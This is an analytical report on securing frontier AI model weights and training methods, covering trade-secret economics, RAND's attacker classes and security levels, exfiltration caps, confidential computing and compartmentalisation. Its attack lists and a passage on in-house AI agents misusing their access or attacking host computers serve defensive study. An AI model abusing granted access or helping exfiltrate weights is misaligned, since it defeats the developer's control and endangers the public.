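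A frontier model is a large innovation in a field where patents are weak, so Mosel's reasoning favours secrecy. But he assumes that a secret holds unless a rival makes the same invention. He acknowledges that reverse engineering and departing staff cause leaks, but leaves them out because they reduce the value of secrecy without changing the overall pattern of choices. That simplification is reasonable for a firm deciding whether to patent, but it doesn't help a developer decide how well to protect its weights.

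The formula can also cover theft. Suppose the rival in the example steals the invention and catches up with the firm. The firm's profit falls from 0.44 to 0.25, unless the rival had already made the invention itself. Preventing an otherwise certain theft is therefore worth about 0.17 if the chance of independent invention is 10 percent, but only 0.02 if it is 90 percent. The commercial case for guarding a secret weakens as independent discovery becomes more likely. The calculation covers only thieves who compete with the firm, so it leaves out misuse.

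### Hosted models and downloaded ones

When a developer runs a model on its own computers, the weights resemble a process because customers never receive them. The model's answers are more like a product, since customers do receive them and the developer wants people to see how good they are. In Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), Rutgers law professor Camilla Hrdy asks how companies can protect generative AI as a trade secret while selling it to the public. According to Rutgers, she argues that developers will combine trade secret law with contracts, using terms of use that limit customers' ability to reverse-engineer the model.

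| Condition for secrecy | Weights of a hosted model | Answers of a hosted model | Weights on a customer's device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers don't receive it | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Hard to reverse-engineer | Met for the numbers, only partly for the abilities | Not met, since rivals can train on them | Irrelevant once the customer can read the file |
| Unlikely to be found independently | Met for the numbers, doubtful for the abilities | Doubtful | Same as for a hosted model |

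A model's weights and its abilities need separate treatment because a rival can train different weights that do the same things. No rival will hit on the same billions of weights. Even a developer that repeated its own training run would normally get different ones, because training starts from random values. In Mosel's model, two inventions count as the same if they cut costs equally, whatever their technical differences. This is also the sensible definition for a developer's profits, because customers pay for what a model can do.

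Comparing model weights to a secret process is slightly misleading, because a secret process is mostly know-how. In AI, the know-how lies in the training methods, which produce the weights. The weights are more like a factory machine that an intruder could duplicate in minutes.

A developer that lets customers download the weights, or ships them inside a phone or laptop, loses the protection that a process has. Software companies can sell a program without its readable source code, but a model developer that does this has to hand over the valuable part, because customers need the weights file to run the model. The developer may encrypt the weights on a device, but the device has to decrypt them to run the model, so secrecy depends on hardware the customer holds.

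Figures from Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, give some idea of what this costs commercially. Open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4 percent of the money, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*. Mozilla supports open models, and the gap doesn't measure lost income because some developers who publish weights never meant to charge for them. The figures do show that a model can earn very little and still be widely available to people who might misuse it.

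### Where weights differ from factory secrets

A thief who has learned a secret process still has to make it work. Levin and colleagues asked managers how much it would cost to duplicate a competitor's innovation, as a share of what the competitor had spent on research. For a major unpatented process, the typical answer was more than half in 110 of 127 lines of business and less than a quarter in only five. The managers were thinking of rivals who still had to discover how the process worked, so a thief with the plans would spend less. But the thief may still lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that nobody has written down.

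Firms can also divide a process so that few people know all of it. Hall and colleagues give the example of Thomas's English muffins, where the basic recipe, the moisture of the mixture and the baking were separate parts of the secret. Reportedly, only seven employees knew every step. A copied weights file, by contrast, is already complete. But the thief gets only one finished model and needs skilled people to improve or replace it. A rival company that wants a line of products would need such people, but a criminal who wants one particular capability might not.

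A single breach can also harm a developer far more than it would harm most manufacturers. A manufacturer can have many trade secrets. DuPont's lawsuit against Kolon Industries over Kevlar, a synthetic fibre, involved 149. Suppose a firm has twenty equally valuable secrets, each with a 5 percent chance of escaping in a given year. It loses one a year on average and almost never loses many at once. A developer with only one important file, and the same 5 percent chance of losing it, loses that file about one year in twenty. Secrecy protects 95 percent of innovations on average in both cases, but the developer is much more likely to lose everything.

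A court can't make leaked information secret again. Hall and colleagues quote a legal commentator's remark that "the trade secret smoke is out of the bottle" whatever the judgment. The leak hurts the developer's profits less if it soon releases a better model, but a new release does little to prevent misuse of the leaked weights.

Managers in the surveys were mostly thinking of commercial imitators, not intelligence services. The Yale questionnaire listed seven ways to learn about a rival's technology, and none was burglary, bribery or espionage. In studies of trade secret cases that Hall and colleagues cite, most of the people accused were employees, former employees or business partners. But Hall and colleagues suggest that thefts by outsiders may be hard to prove, so their small share of court cases does not mean these thefts are rare.

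The survey scores could reflect some espionage, since a manager who knew that foreign agents had stolen a process, and that the theft had hurt the company, had reason to rate secrecy lower. But the scores don't separate such losses from those caused by ordinary leaks.

A manager might rate secrecy as highly effective because it is valuable when it works, without expecting it to work against a determined thief. The ratings therefore don't measure the probability that a secret will survive an attack. The economist Zvi Griliches made a related criticism in comments published with Levin and colleagues' paper. He pointed out that the questions about secrecy and lead time were about "different ways of succeeding" and didn't explain how a firm could achieve either.

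Griliches also tested whether managers in different industries gave different answers, using the ratio of the variation between industries to the variation within them. A ratio near 1 means no detectable difference. The ratio was 2.8 for product patents but only 1.2 for secrecy, too low to rule out chance. So it would make little sense to find the industry most like AI and use its Yale secrecy rating. Levin and colleagues also found that how well patents worked was related to the cost and time of imitation, but found no strong relationship for secrecy or any other mechanism. The secrecy ratings evidently measured something other than how long a rival would need to catch up.

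The results also depend on how often anyone tries to take a secret. If rivals try to take one secret in ten and always succeed, secrecy still protects 90 percent of the firm's innovations. The score reflects both how many attempts are made and how many succeed, so it can't be applied to frontier weights, which are a more attractive target than the average manufacturing process.

Survey answers also depend on the respondent's job. Levin and colleagues surveyed research managers, while Cockburn and Henderson, whose survey Hall and colleagues describe, asked companies' senior intellectual property lawyers. Half of these lawyers named patents as their company's most valuable intellectual property, and 12 percent named trade secrets. Neither the managers nor the lawyers were especially qualified to judge whether a computer network could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

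The surveys don't measure harm to third parties. If someone stole a chemical company's process and used it to make a poison, but didn't compete with the company, a manager there could still truthfully report that secrecy had protected the company's competitive advantage.

### Which findings carry over

One argument for applying the findings is that hosted weights are better suited to secrecy than almost anything the manufacturers had. Customers don't receive the weights, employees can't memorise them, and rivals won't rediscover the same numbers. Managers thought secrecy had protected about half of their innovations under worse conditions, so on this view it should protect weights at least as well.

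Evidence from industries closer to AI also offers support. Hall and colleagues report a 2008 survey of about 1,300 young American software and biotechnology companies. The software companies relied most on lead time and largely avoided patents, which they considered expensive to enforce and easy to invent around. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025) apply the same economic ideas to generative AI and expect tight control of complementary assets to lead to a concentrated market, as it did with earlier technologies.

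The opposing argument is that weights are easy to steal for some of the same reasons that they are hard to rediscover. Nobody can work out or remember such a long list of numbers, but a thief can simply copy it. Manufacturers' secrets were often spread among people, documents and machines, which gave them some protection even from someone who got inside. A developer whose secret is a single file has to create that protection itself. Levin and colleagues observe that an innovator gains lead time naturally but has to make a deliberate effort to keep a secret. The managers' scores for secrecy therefore partly reflected their own companies' precautions, which tell us little about an AI developer's security.

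There is a good case for applying the findings to commercial rivals that learn through their own research, publications or new employees. The case is much weaker for a thief who breaks in and copies the weights, especially one who doesn't want to sell a product.

The finding that patents do little to protect profits carries over to AI developers. Managers complained mainly that competitors could invent around a patent, and there is no obvious reason this would be harder with neural networks. Ratings of how well patents work also differ reliably between industries, and computers, communications equipment and software all fall towards the low end. But the lawyers thought more highly of patents, which is a reason not to dismiss them altogether.

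Firms' habit of combining mechanisms should also carry over to model weights, because each mechanism blocks only some kinds of copying.

The ranking of secrecy and lead time is less certain, even for protecting profits. It changed in manufacturing between the two surveys, and Mosel's model suggests that for AI it would depend on how likely rivals are to develop equivalent models themselves.

Rankings of secrecy are not evidence of how well model weights can be defended against theft. Managers who ranked secrecy first were comparing it with patents, sales forces and head starts as ways to protect their competitive advantage. They could have ranked it first even if they kept their plans in an unlocked cabinet, as long as nobody had opened it.

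## Preventing the weights file from being copied

RAND (2024) is the most detailed public assessment of who could copy a frontier model's weights, how they would do it and which precautions would stop them. Its conclusions rest mainly on expert judgement because there are too few known thefts for statistical estimates.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that could help someone steal weights, in nine groups. Four groups cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing login details, breaking the system that controls access, and going around that system, for example by finding a forgotten copy. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as planting malicious code in machine-learning software. The other four are eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks; physical entry; attacks through suppliers; and human intelligence, which includes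 bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods, though mostly against other targets.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five classes of attacker, operational capacity 1 to 5 (OC1 to OC5), by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, that should probably stop it.

| Attackers | Largest operation in the class | Level meant to stop them | Examples of what the level adds |
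|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 | Two-step login, access logs, ordinary cloud security |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 | Weights only on servers, tracking of copies, outside testing |
| OC3: crime groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | SL3 | Few central copies, restricted interfaces, insider-threat programme |
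| OC4: standard state operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | SL4 | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on output |
| OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion | SL5 | Complete isolation or purpose-built hardware |

An insider has far less money and expertise than a crime group but already has access. RAND groups the two together because defending against either takes a similar investment, though some of the precautions differ.

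Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. From SL3 upwards, RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, each of which should protect the weights even if all the others fail. It asks for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting through any one layer, two layers cut the chance to 9 percent, four to 0.8 percent and eight to less than 0.01 percent. These figures assume that the layers are independent, which they aren't if an attacker can bribe one administrator to switch off all eight.

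RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Two later projects aim to help developers get there. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first version of a standard for AI data centres. An essay in a collection from IFP, an American think tank, proposes a national sprint to SL5 and was written partly by people who worked on the RAND study.

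The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the first group is right, much of the spending on SL4 and SL5 is wasted. The spending on SL5 is also wasted if the second group is right. RAND had no data that could settle the disagreement.

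### How the experts estimated the odds

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists, security staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. It asked them how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, on a scale from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent). RAND then showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. The final scores are RAND's interpretation of the central expert opinion, and RAND overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when there were known cases of it.

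The next table converts some of the scores into percentages.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 40–60 | 60–80 | over 80 | over 80 | over 80 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | up to 20 | 20–40 | 60–80 | over 80 | over 80 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 20–40 | 20–40 | 40–60 | over 80 | over 80 |
| Bribing someone | up to 20 | up to 20 | 60–80 | 60–80 | over 80 |
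| Getting a spy hired | up to 20 | up to 20 | up to 20 | 40–60 | over 80 |
| Reaching an isolated network | up to 20 | up to 20 | 20–40 | 20–40 | 60–80 |
| Reading signals that leak from equipment | up to 20 | up to 20 | up to 20 | 20–40 | 40–60 |

Two of these rows show that some methods depend on resources much more than others. An amateur has roughly even odds of tricking an employee, and a crime group's odds are about as good as a major state's. Most crime groups could not get a spy hired, but a top-priority state operation has more than an 80 percent chance of doing so. Of the 38 methods, the experts gave such an operation more than an 80 percent chance of success on 20, and gave amateurs a 40 percent chance or better on only three.

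The odds of stealing the weights differ from these scores because RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, and a theft usually takes several steps. Three steps that each have a 50 percent chance of success would all succeed only one time in eight. The scores are also mostly based on an average technology company at SL1, so they overstate the odds against a better-defended one. Repeated attempts raise the odds. An operation with a 20 percent chance of success has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, and RAND thinks the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year.

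The scores are also rough because RAND describes them inconsistently, in one place as the odds for the most capable attacker in a class and in another as the odds for an arbitrary one. Experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states, so the estimates are weakest for the attackers that worry governments most. They also agreed more about hacking than about spies, suppliers or physical entry.

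### A standard for the third level

In August 2026 RAND published a detailed standard for its third security level, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*. It contains 262 security controls, adapted from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which address 31 methods of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. That number is close to what the 2024 scores imply, since those gave crime groups and insiders a better than one-in-five chance of succeeding with 29 of the 38 methods.

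RAND designed the standard so that a developer could introduce the controls in stages over 6 to 12 months, though a real developer might take longer. That timeline makes SL3 a realistic near-term goal, whereas parts of SL5 might take years.

A long list of controls can also become a box-ticking exercise. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that companies may work towards whatever an auditor measures without becoming much harder to attack. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in stricter checks. The concern is still reasonable, because an attacker needs only one method that the developer has overlooked.

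### Fewer copies

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a developer can reduce the risk by keeping fewer copies. At SL2, the developer stores the weights on servers, never on laptops, and tracks any copies that researchers make. At SL3, it keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, and staff can't make more copies on their own. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve copying the whole file to a new data centre.

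Centralising copies of the weights addresses the risk that one is forgotten or badly protected. RAND's experts thought most state operations could exploit such a copy. Centralisation also makes the other controls cheaper because the developer has fewer machines to guard. Training methods are harder to centralise because many people need to know them, and RAND has a separate framework for protecting them.

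A developer can forbid unnecessary copies of the weights, but a popular service still needs many, because one machine can't serve millions of people. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that weights are less exposed during training, when they keep changing and stay on a few tightly managed clusters. Once the model is in service, the finished weights sit unchanged for long periods in the memory of many chips, often in data centres that the developer rents.

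### Fewer people, and closer checks on them

Restricting who can use the weights leaves an attacker with fewer people to bribe and fewer accounts to hijack. RAND's SL3 benchmark suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights under strict output limits, at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies.

Limiting the number of authorised people can greatly reduce the risk that one of them helps a thief. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so each year, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent a year with 1,000 people, about 10 percent with 100, and 2 percent with 20. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because an attacker who knew who the 20 were could concentrate on them.

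Experts disagreed sharply about how far to reduce the number of people with access to the weights. Some told RAND that the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or unworkable, since researchers need to experiment with models to improve them.

An insider-threat programme tries to catch employees who would steal the weights. At SL3 the developer checks every employee's background, screens people with sensitive access every six months, and trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, colleagues had noticed something worrying before the arrest. Encouraging staff to report concerns could catch some thieves earlier. But in most of these cases apparently nobody noticed, and the figure leaves out employees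 who were never caught.

Gekker and colleagues recommend checking people's finances, foreign contacts and other signs that they might be open to bribery or pressure, and repeating the checks when their access changes. They also warn that excessive vetting can slow research and put off talented recruits.

Governments that vet people far more thoroughly than AI companies do have still employed spies. RAND's examples include Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba while working in American military intelligence. Vetting also can't rule out coercion that starts later, such as a threat to an employee's family, so the SL5 benchmark includes physical protection and counterintelligence support for people with access to sensitive material.

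### Using the weights without reading them

Most work on a model doesn't require anyone to read the weights file. Customers never do, and many researchers can work through a program that accepts only certain requests. At SL3 everyone has to use a restricted interface of this kind, so an authorised employee, or an intruder using that employee's account, can't just copy the file. RAND offers three versions:

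- Security staff approve a fixed set of functions, such as running the model on some text or passing training corrections through it.
- Researchers run any code they like, but on a server that releases very little data.
- Researchers read the weights freely on an isolated network, in a room where they can't bring or remove electronic devices.

Functions that look harmless can leak the weights even if none of them copies the file. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight, which a thief could call repeatedly until he had them all. The security team therefore has to consider what someone could learn from a long series of requests, which is much harder than checking that no function copies the file.

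Isolation is more robust but slows people down. Some common tools for finding faults in a model or studying how it works internally need full access to the weights, so they don't meet the SL3 requirement. A developer that adopts this requirement would have to change the tools or move the work into an isolated room. This is one reason security staff and researchers may disagree about an interface even if both want to prevent theft.

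### Protecting the weights in memory

Encryption protects a file in storage or on its way between machines, but the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing tries to protect the weights while they are decrypted. The processor has a closed-off area, called a trusted execution environment, that other software on the machine can't read. The hardware first proves which program is running there. If the program is the approved one, it can decrypt the weights there, run the model and release only the answers.

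This technique should stop a cloud company's administrator, or a hacker who controls the rest of the machine, from reading the weights. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly supported it, though in 2024 RAND thought it wasn't ready for everyday use with AI chips. Gekker and colleagues report that by 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI were working to bring it into production, as were Amazon and Anthropic. They still see a large gap between demonstrations and working systems, and say most current efforts cover running models, not training them.

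A more basic weakness, according to Jain and colleagues, is that Nvidia's confidential-computing chips restrict who can read their main memory but don't encrypt its contents. Someone with physical access could therefore still recover the weights with a probe. Every connected machine also has to support the protection, or there will be a gap. Jain and colleagues estimate that the protection slows responses by about 10 to 20 percent, and say that most models still run without it.

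The CloakLM system makes stolen memory contents harder to use. AI software normally stores a model's weights in large, orderly blocks, so a thief who copies the raw memory can work out where each layer begins and ends. Earlier researchers had reconstructed a neural network exactly by intercepting data passing between a computer and its AI chip. CloakLM limits how much an eavesdropper can collect from this connection, shuffles the layers, and scatters the weights across the chip's physical memory. The legitimate software has a map of where everything is.

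Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on two families of open-weight models, Llama and Qwen, and report that it resisted both eavesdropping and memory copying while the models ran at nearly normal speed. CloakLM does not protect against someone who takes over the operating system of the machine running the model, because that person can read the map. The scrambled memory also still contains the real weights, so a patient thief might work out their order. Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy", which fairly describes what shuffling can do.

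A more ambitious approach is to keep the weights inside special hardware that can run the model but has no way of releasing them. RAND compares this hardware with the tamper-resistant devices that hold the most sensitive encryption keys on the internet. Even a group of corrupt employees couldn't get the weights out through the device's normal functions. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked such hardware eighth among their priorities and confidential computing fourth.

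In 2024 RAND knew of no device of this kind for AI. A large model runs across many chips that have to exchange data quickly, and the developer needs a way to load the weights onto new devices as demand grows. Each of those steps could give a thief a chance to steal the weights. Training may also have to take place elsewhere, which would expose the weights before they reach the module. The hardware wouldn't stop distillation, either.

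### Limits on outgoing data

A model's weights are much larger than its answers, so a developer can cap the amount of data that leaves the machines and still run a service. The cap doesn't need to recognise a theft. It simply makes copying the whole file slow. The time needed is:

days = (number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8) ÷ (compression factor × bytes allowed per day)

A model with one trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up 1 TB. If the developer allows 10 GB of data out a day and a thief uses all of that allowance, copying the file takes 100 days. If the thief first compresses the file to a quarter of its size, copying takes 25 days. Research on compression suggests that a thief could shrink the file considerably and still have a useful model. RAND advises developers to assume that the file can be compressed to at most a tenth of its actual size, which would cut the time to 10 days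 or less.

The table applies the same formula to stricter caps that RAND suggests. The 50 GB figure is 5 percent of the file per year, RAND's rough limit for all connections at SL4. The lowest figure is RAND's example for a server where researchers can run their own code.

| Cap on outgoing data | Full 1 TB file | Compressed fourfold | Compressed tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB a day | 100 days | 25 days | 10 days |
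| 50 GB a year | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| 400 KB an hour | 285 years | 71 years | 29 years |

At SL4, RAND wants hardware such as low-capacity cables to enforce the cap, so that an intruder can't remove it by changing software.

Legitimate traffic counts towards the cap too. A 750-word answer is about 4.5 KB, so a cap of 10 GB a day allows about 2.2 million such answers. A cap of 50 GB a year allows about 30,000 a day. That might be enough for a research group, but a service that sends ten million such answers a day would need more than 300 installations, each with its own copy of the weights. Experts argued heatedly over caps. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and seriously disruptive. Whether a cap is practical probably depends largely on how much traffic the machines handle.

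Individual allowances can undermine a cap as well. RAND suggests that approved researchers might each have 1 GB of output a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could copy out 50 GB a month. At that rate, the full file would take 20 months, but a version compressed fourfold would take only five.

A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage device, so the higher levels also restrict devices near the machines. A thief also may not need the entire file. In some models, different parts of the network handle different inputs, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities.

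A cap slows theft, but the delay only helps if the developer notices the theft before it is complete. Developers can look for unusual traffic, and some might plant a fake weights file that raises an alarm when anyone opens it. RAND includes such traps at SL3 but notes that many experts think they don't work.

### Known thefts and leaks

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a closed model's weights. The Meta and Mistral leaks involved weights that the developers had shared with outside partners, and neither required an attacker to defeat the controls described here. They are good evidence that sharing a file widely makes a leak more likely, but little evidence of how well a developer's own systems would resist an intelligence service. At SL3, RAND allows no third-party service to access the weights.

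The lack of publicly known thefts could mean that developers' security has worked or that few attackers have tried, but thefts may also have gone unnoticed or unreported. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The lack of reported thefts is reassuring only to the extent that thefts would become public. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model. Hearing of no such theft should lower that estimate to about 4 percent if nine in ten would become public, but only to about 26 percent if two in ten would. A criminal group that sold a stolen model or a company that built a product on one would probably attract attention, so the lack of reports is stronger evidence against those thefts than against theft by a state that kept the model for its own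 use.

Organisations with strong reasons to protect their files have still lost them. RAND points to the theft of hacking tools from the National Security Agency and the CIA, and to breaches at Google and Microsoft. None of these involved model weights, but the stolen tools, like weights, were files that worked for whoever copied them. A well-funded AI company that takes security seriously could therefore still lose its weights.

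### Where developers stand

There are few public estimates of how well AI developers protect their weights. When RAND announced its study in 2024, it named seven measures that developers should prioritise, including centralising copies of the weights, authorising fewer people to access them, hardening interfaces and running insider-threat programmes. It said that none was in wide use but that companies could introduce all of them within a year, which means they could have finished in 2025.

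A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, puts most AI developers at SL2 or SL3 and estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. This is weak evidence, because the post is undated and an outsider can't easily inspect a company's defences. The difference between SL2 and SL3 is important because only the higher level is designed to stop insiders.

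Better estimates would require independent inspections, but Gekker and colleagues say that companies and regulators still lack practical ways to check whether an AI developer meets a security standard. Even on the most favourable reading of the forum estimate, most developers are below the level that RAND considers necessary against standard state operations.

### AI systems as attackers

RAND defined its classes of attacker by the number of skilled people they could pay. AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws make that number a poorer measure of an attacker's ability, because a small group can use software to do work that once took a team. Gekker and colleagues report that AI systems solved fewer than 14 percent of real-world coding tasks in early 2024, and the best solved more than 75 percent by late 2025. Hacking is different from coding, but OpenAI's agents showed that AI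 systems could do that too when they broke into Hugging Face's computers in 2026.

RAND's 2024 scores suggest how much AI could help attackers. An attacker in the second class had a 20 to 40 percent chance of finding and using an unknown software flaw, compared with 60 to 80 percent for one in the third class. The gap was the same for flaws in machine-learning software and for attacks through suppliers. If AI gives a single hacker the technical abilities of a ten-person team, SL2 may no longer stop the people it was designed to stop. AI would help less with bribing an engineer or entering a guarded building. RAND marked seven methods as likely to change very rapidly, including social engineering, password cracking and all five attacks specific to AI.

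Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws in their own software. They then have to install the fixes everywhere, and RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to seven days for critical updates to systems in service. That may be too long if attackers can use AI to exploit a newly announced flaw within hours. Controls that don't depend on flawless software, such as physical isolation and hardware caps on outgoing data, should remain more effective.

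A developer's own models are also a potential threat. An AI agent that writes code or manages machines inside the company has some of a trusted employee's access, and it might misuse that access or let an outsider take control of it. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked research on AI systems attacking the computers that host them fifth for cost-effectiveness. Background checks don't work on an agent, but a developer can still limit what it may read, require human approval for sensitive changes and cap the data it can send out.

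## Keeping training methods secret

A developer can keep its weights safe and still lose its lead, because a rival that learns how to train an equally good model doesn't need them. This is mainly a commercial loss, since a criminal group without a large data centre can do little with a training recipe except sell it. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that methods for improving a finished model are often cheap, so a small team could use them to get more out of an open-weight model.

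### What there is to steal

Algorithmic insights range from ideas for designing a network to tricks for running it cheaply. RAND gives the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as one example. Earlier language models mostly processed a text one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with each other at once, which suits AI chips because they do many calculations in parallel.

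Another example is the Chinchilla paper's finding that, for a fixed computing budget, developers had often made their models too large and trained them on too little text. The cost of training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so a developer can train a model half the size on twice as much text for the same money. An engineer could explain this finding to a competitor in a few minutes.

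Better training methods save a great deal of money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods were two years out of date would need about eight times as much computing power as the leader to get the same result.

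Better training methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, which competed with leading American models on several tests. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

Methods are harder to protect than weights partly because they are so small. If a complete training system has 50,000 lines of code, at 40 characters a line, it takes up 2 megabytes. RAND's cap of 400 kilobytes an hour could delay the theft of a large weights file for decades, but it would delay the theft of this code by only five hours. A written summary of the main ideas would be copied out in seconds.

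Methods also exist in many places. A developer can keep its weights off laptops, but its researchers need code on their machines, and they discuss their work in documents, meetings and chat channels. Even if all of that were secure, the researchers would still remember what they had done, including what had failed. Knowing what failed would help a rival decide which experiments to run.

Some methods become visible as soon as a product goes on sale. Outsiders can partly infer a model's design from its answers and response times. Anyone could see that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were a new kind of product. Other methods leave no obvious trace, so they are easier to keep secret.

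### What the experts thought

To find out how an outsider might obtain these methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. They also interviewed eight experts individually. The participants judged which attacks each of RAND's five classes of attacker could carry out and which precautions would help. The researchers converted these yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5, so a high score may reflect wide agreement that an attack is possible more than a high chance of success.

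The study lists 44 methods of attack, 38 of them from RAND's earlier study of weights. Most of the six new methods involve watching, listening to or talking to people. Four are spying on a building from outside, planting recording devices inside it, looking over someone's shoulder at a screen, and getting information from former employees. The fifth is elicitation, in which someone steers an apparently friendly conversation with a researcher towards a secret, perhaps over dinner at a conference. The researcher may never realise what happened. The sixth is tampering with a model's training data so that the model later leaks information.

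Eavesdropping threatens methods much more than weights, because someone can explain a method in a sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a 2014 experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects, including a bag of crisps, vibrating with the sound.

The experts were most worried about human sources, which they rated as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. That rating can't apply equally to every method, since RAND's earlier experts gave amateurs at most a 20 percent chance of bribing someone or getting a spy hired. It fits better with the examples Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out, such as tricking staff and learning from former employees, which depend more on the developer's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

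A company's own AI tools can also leak its methods. A coding assistant that can read all the company's code may suggest a secret technique to an engineer who isn't allowed to open the file it came from. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat assistant that let attackers extract code from other people's private projects.

### Working in compartments

The study's main recommendation is compartmentalisation, dividing secrets into groups and giving each person access only to the groups they need. No single employee then knows everything, and a spy or hacker who gets into one compartment learns only some of the secrets. The experts strongly agreed that this was necessary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. Compartments begin at level 2.

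They illustrate the levels with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has found a recipe that makes training much cheaper, and she needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data. With no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At level 1, the company has good ordinary security, but any employee can still open the recipe.

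| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What else changes at work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | Security training, encrypted devices, formal exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | An authorised researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer | No personal devices for research, clear desks, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
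| 4 | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden marker | No outside AI coding assistants, travel needs approval, searches on leaving secure areas |
| 5 | An administrative office passes on her request, and the summary arrives on a storage device under a two-person rule | No remote work on secret methods, separate buildings, possibly living on site |

Level 2 depends on managers' judgement and a habit of sharing less. At level 3, each compartment has a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. The first request between two teams triggers an alert, and someone collecting secrets from many compartments would leave a trail of such requests.

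At level 4, each compartment has separate encryption keys, so a hacker who controls every server Dr. Chen's team uses still can't read the other team's files. Software also tracks any document she bases on the summary and stops her from sending it to unauthorised places. Staff must report relationships that might expose them to pressure, and the company reviews papers and blog posts that touch on sensitive work. By level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in the other compartment.

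Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers already have levels 1 and 2 or should want them. They compare level 3 to what security-conscious defence contractors do, and say levels 4 and 5 might require government help. It may be sensible for a developer to choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its methods, because restrictions on methods affect many more people's daily work.

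Experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about physical security. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping were worth the money, while most of those with an intelligence background thought them essential against states. Precautions that would slow research were also controversial. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense. Only one of the 20 participants was listed as an expert in AI research, so the study is better evidence about threats than about how much security AI researchers could tolerate.

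### How quickly methods get out

Industrial secrets have rarely lasted long. The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Within 12 to 18 months, rivals generally knew that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process, and within about a year they knew in detail what it was and how it worked. The second period presumably starts later, since a firm decides to develop a product before it has one to keep secret.

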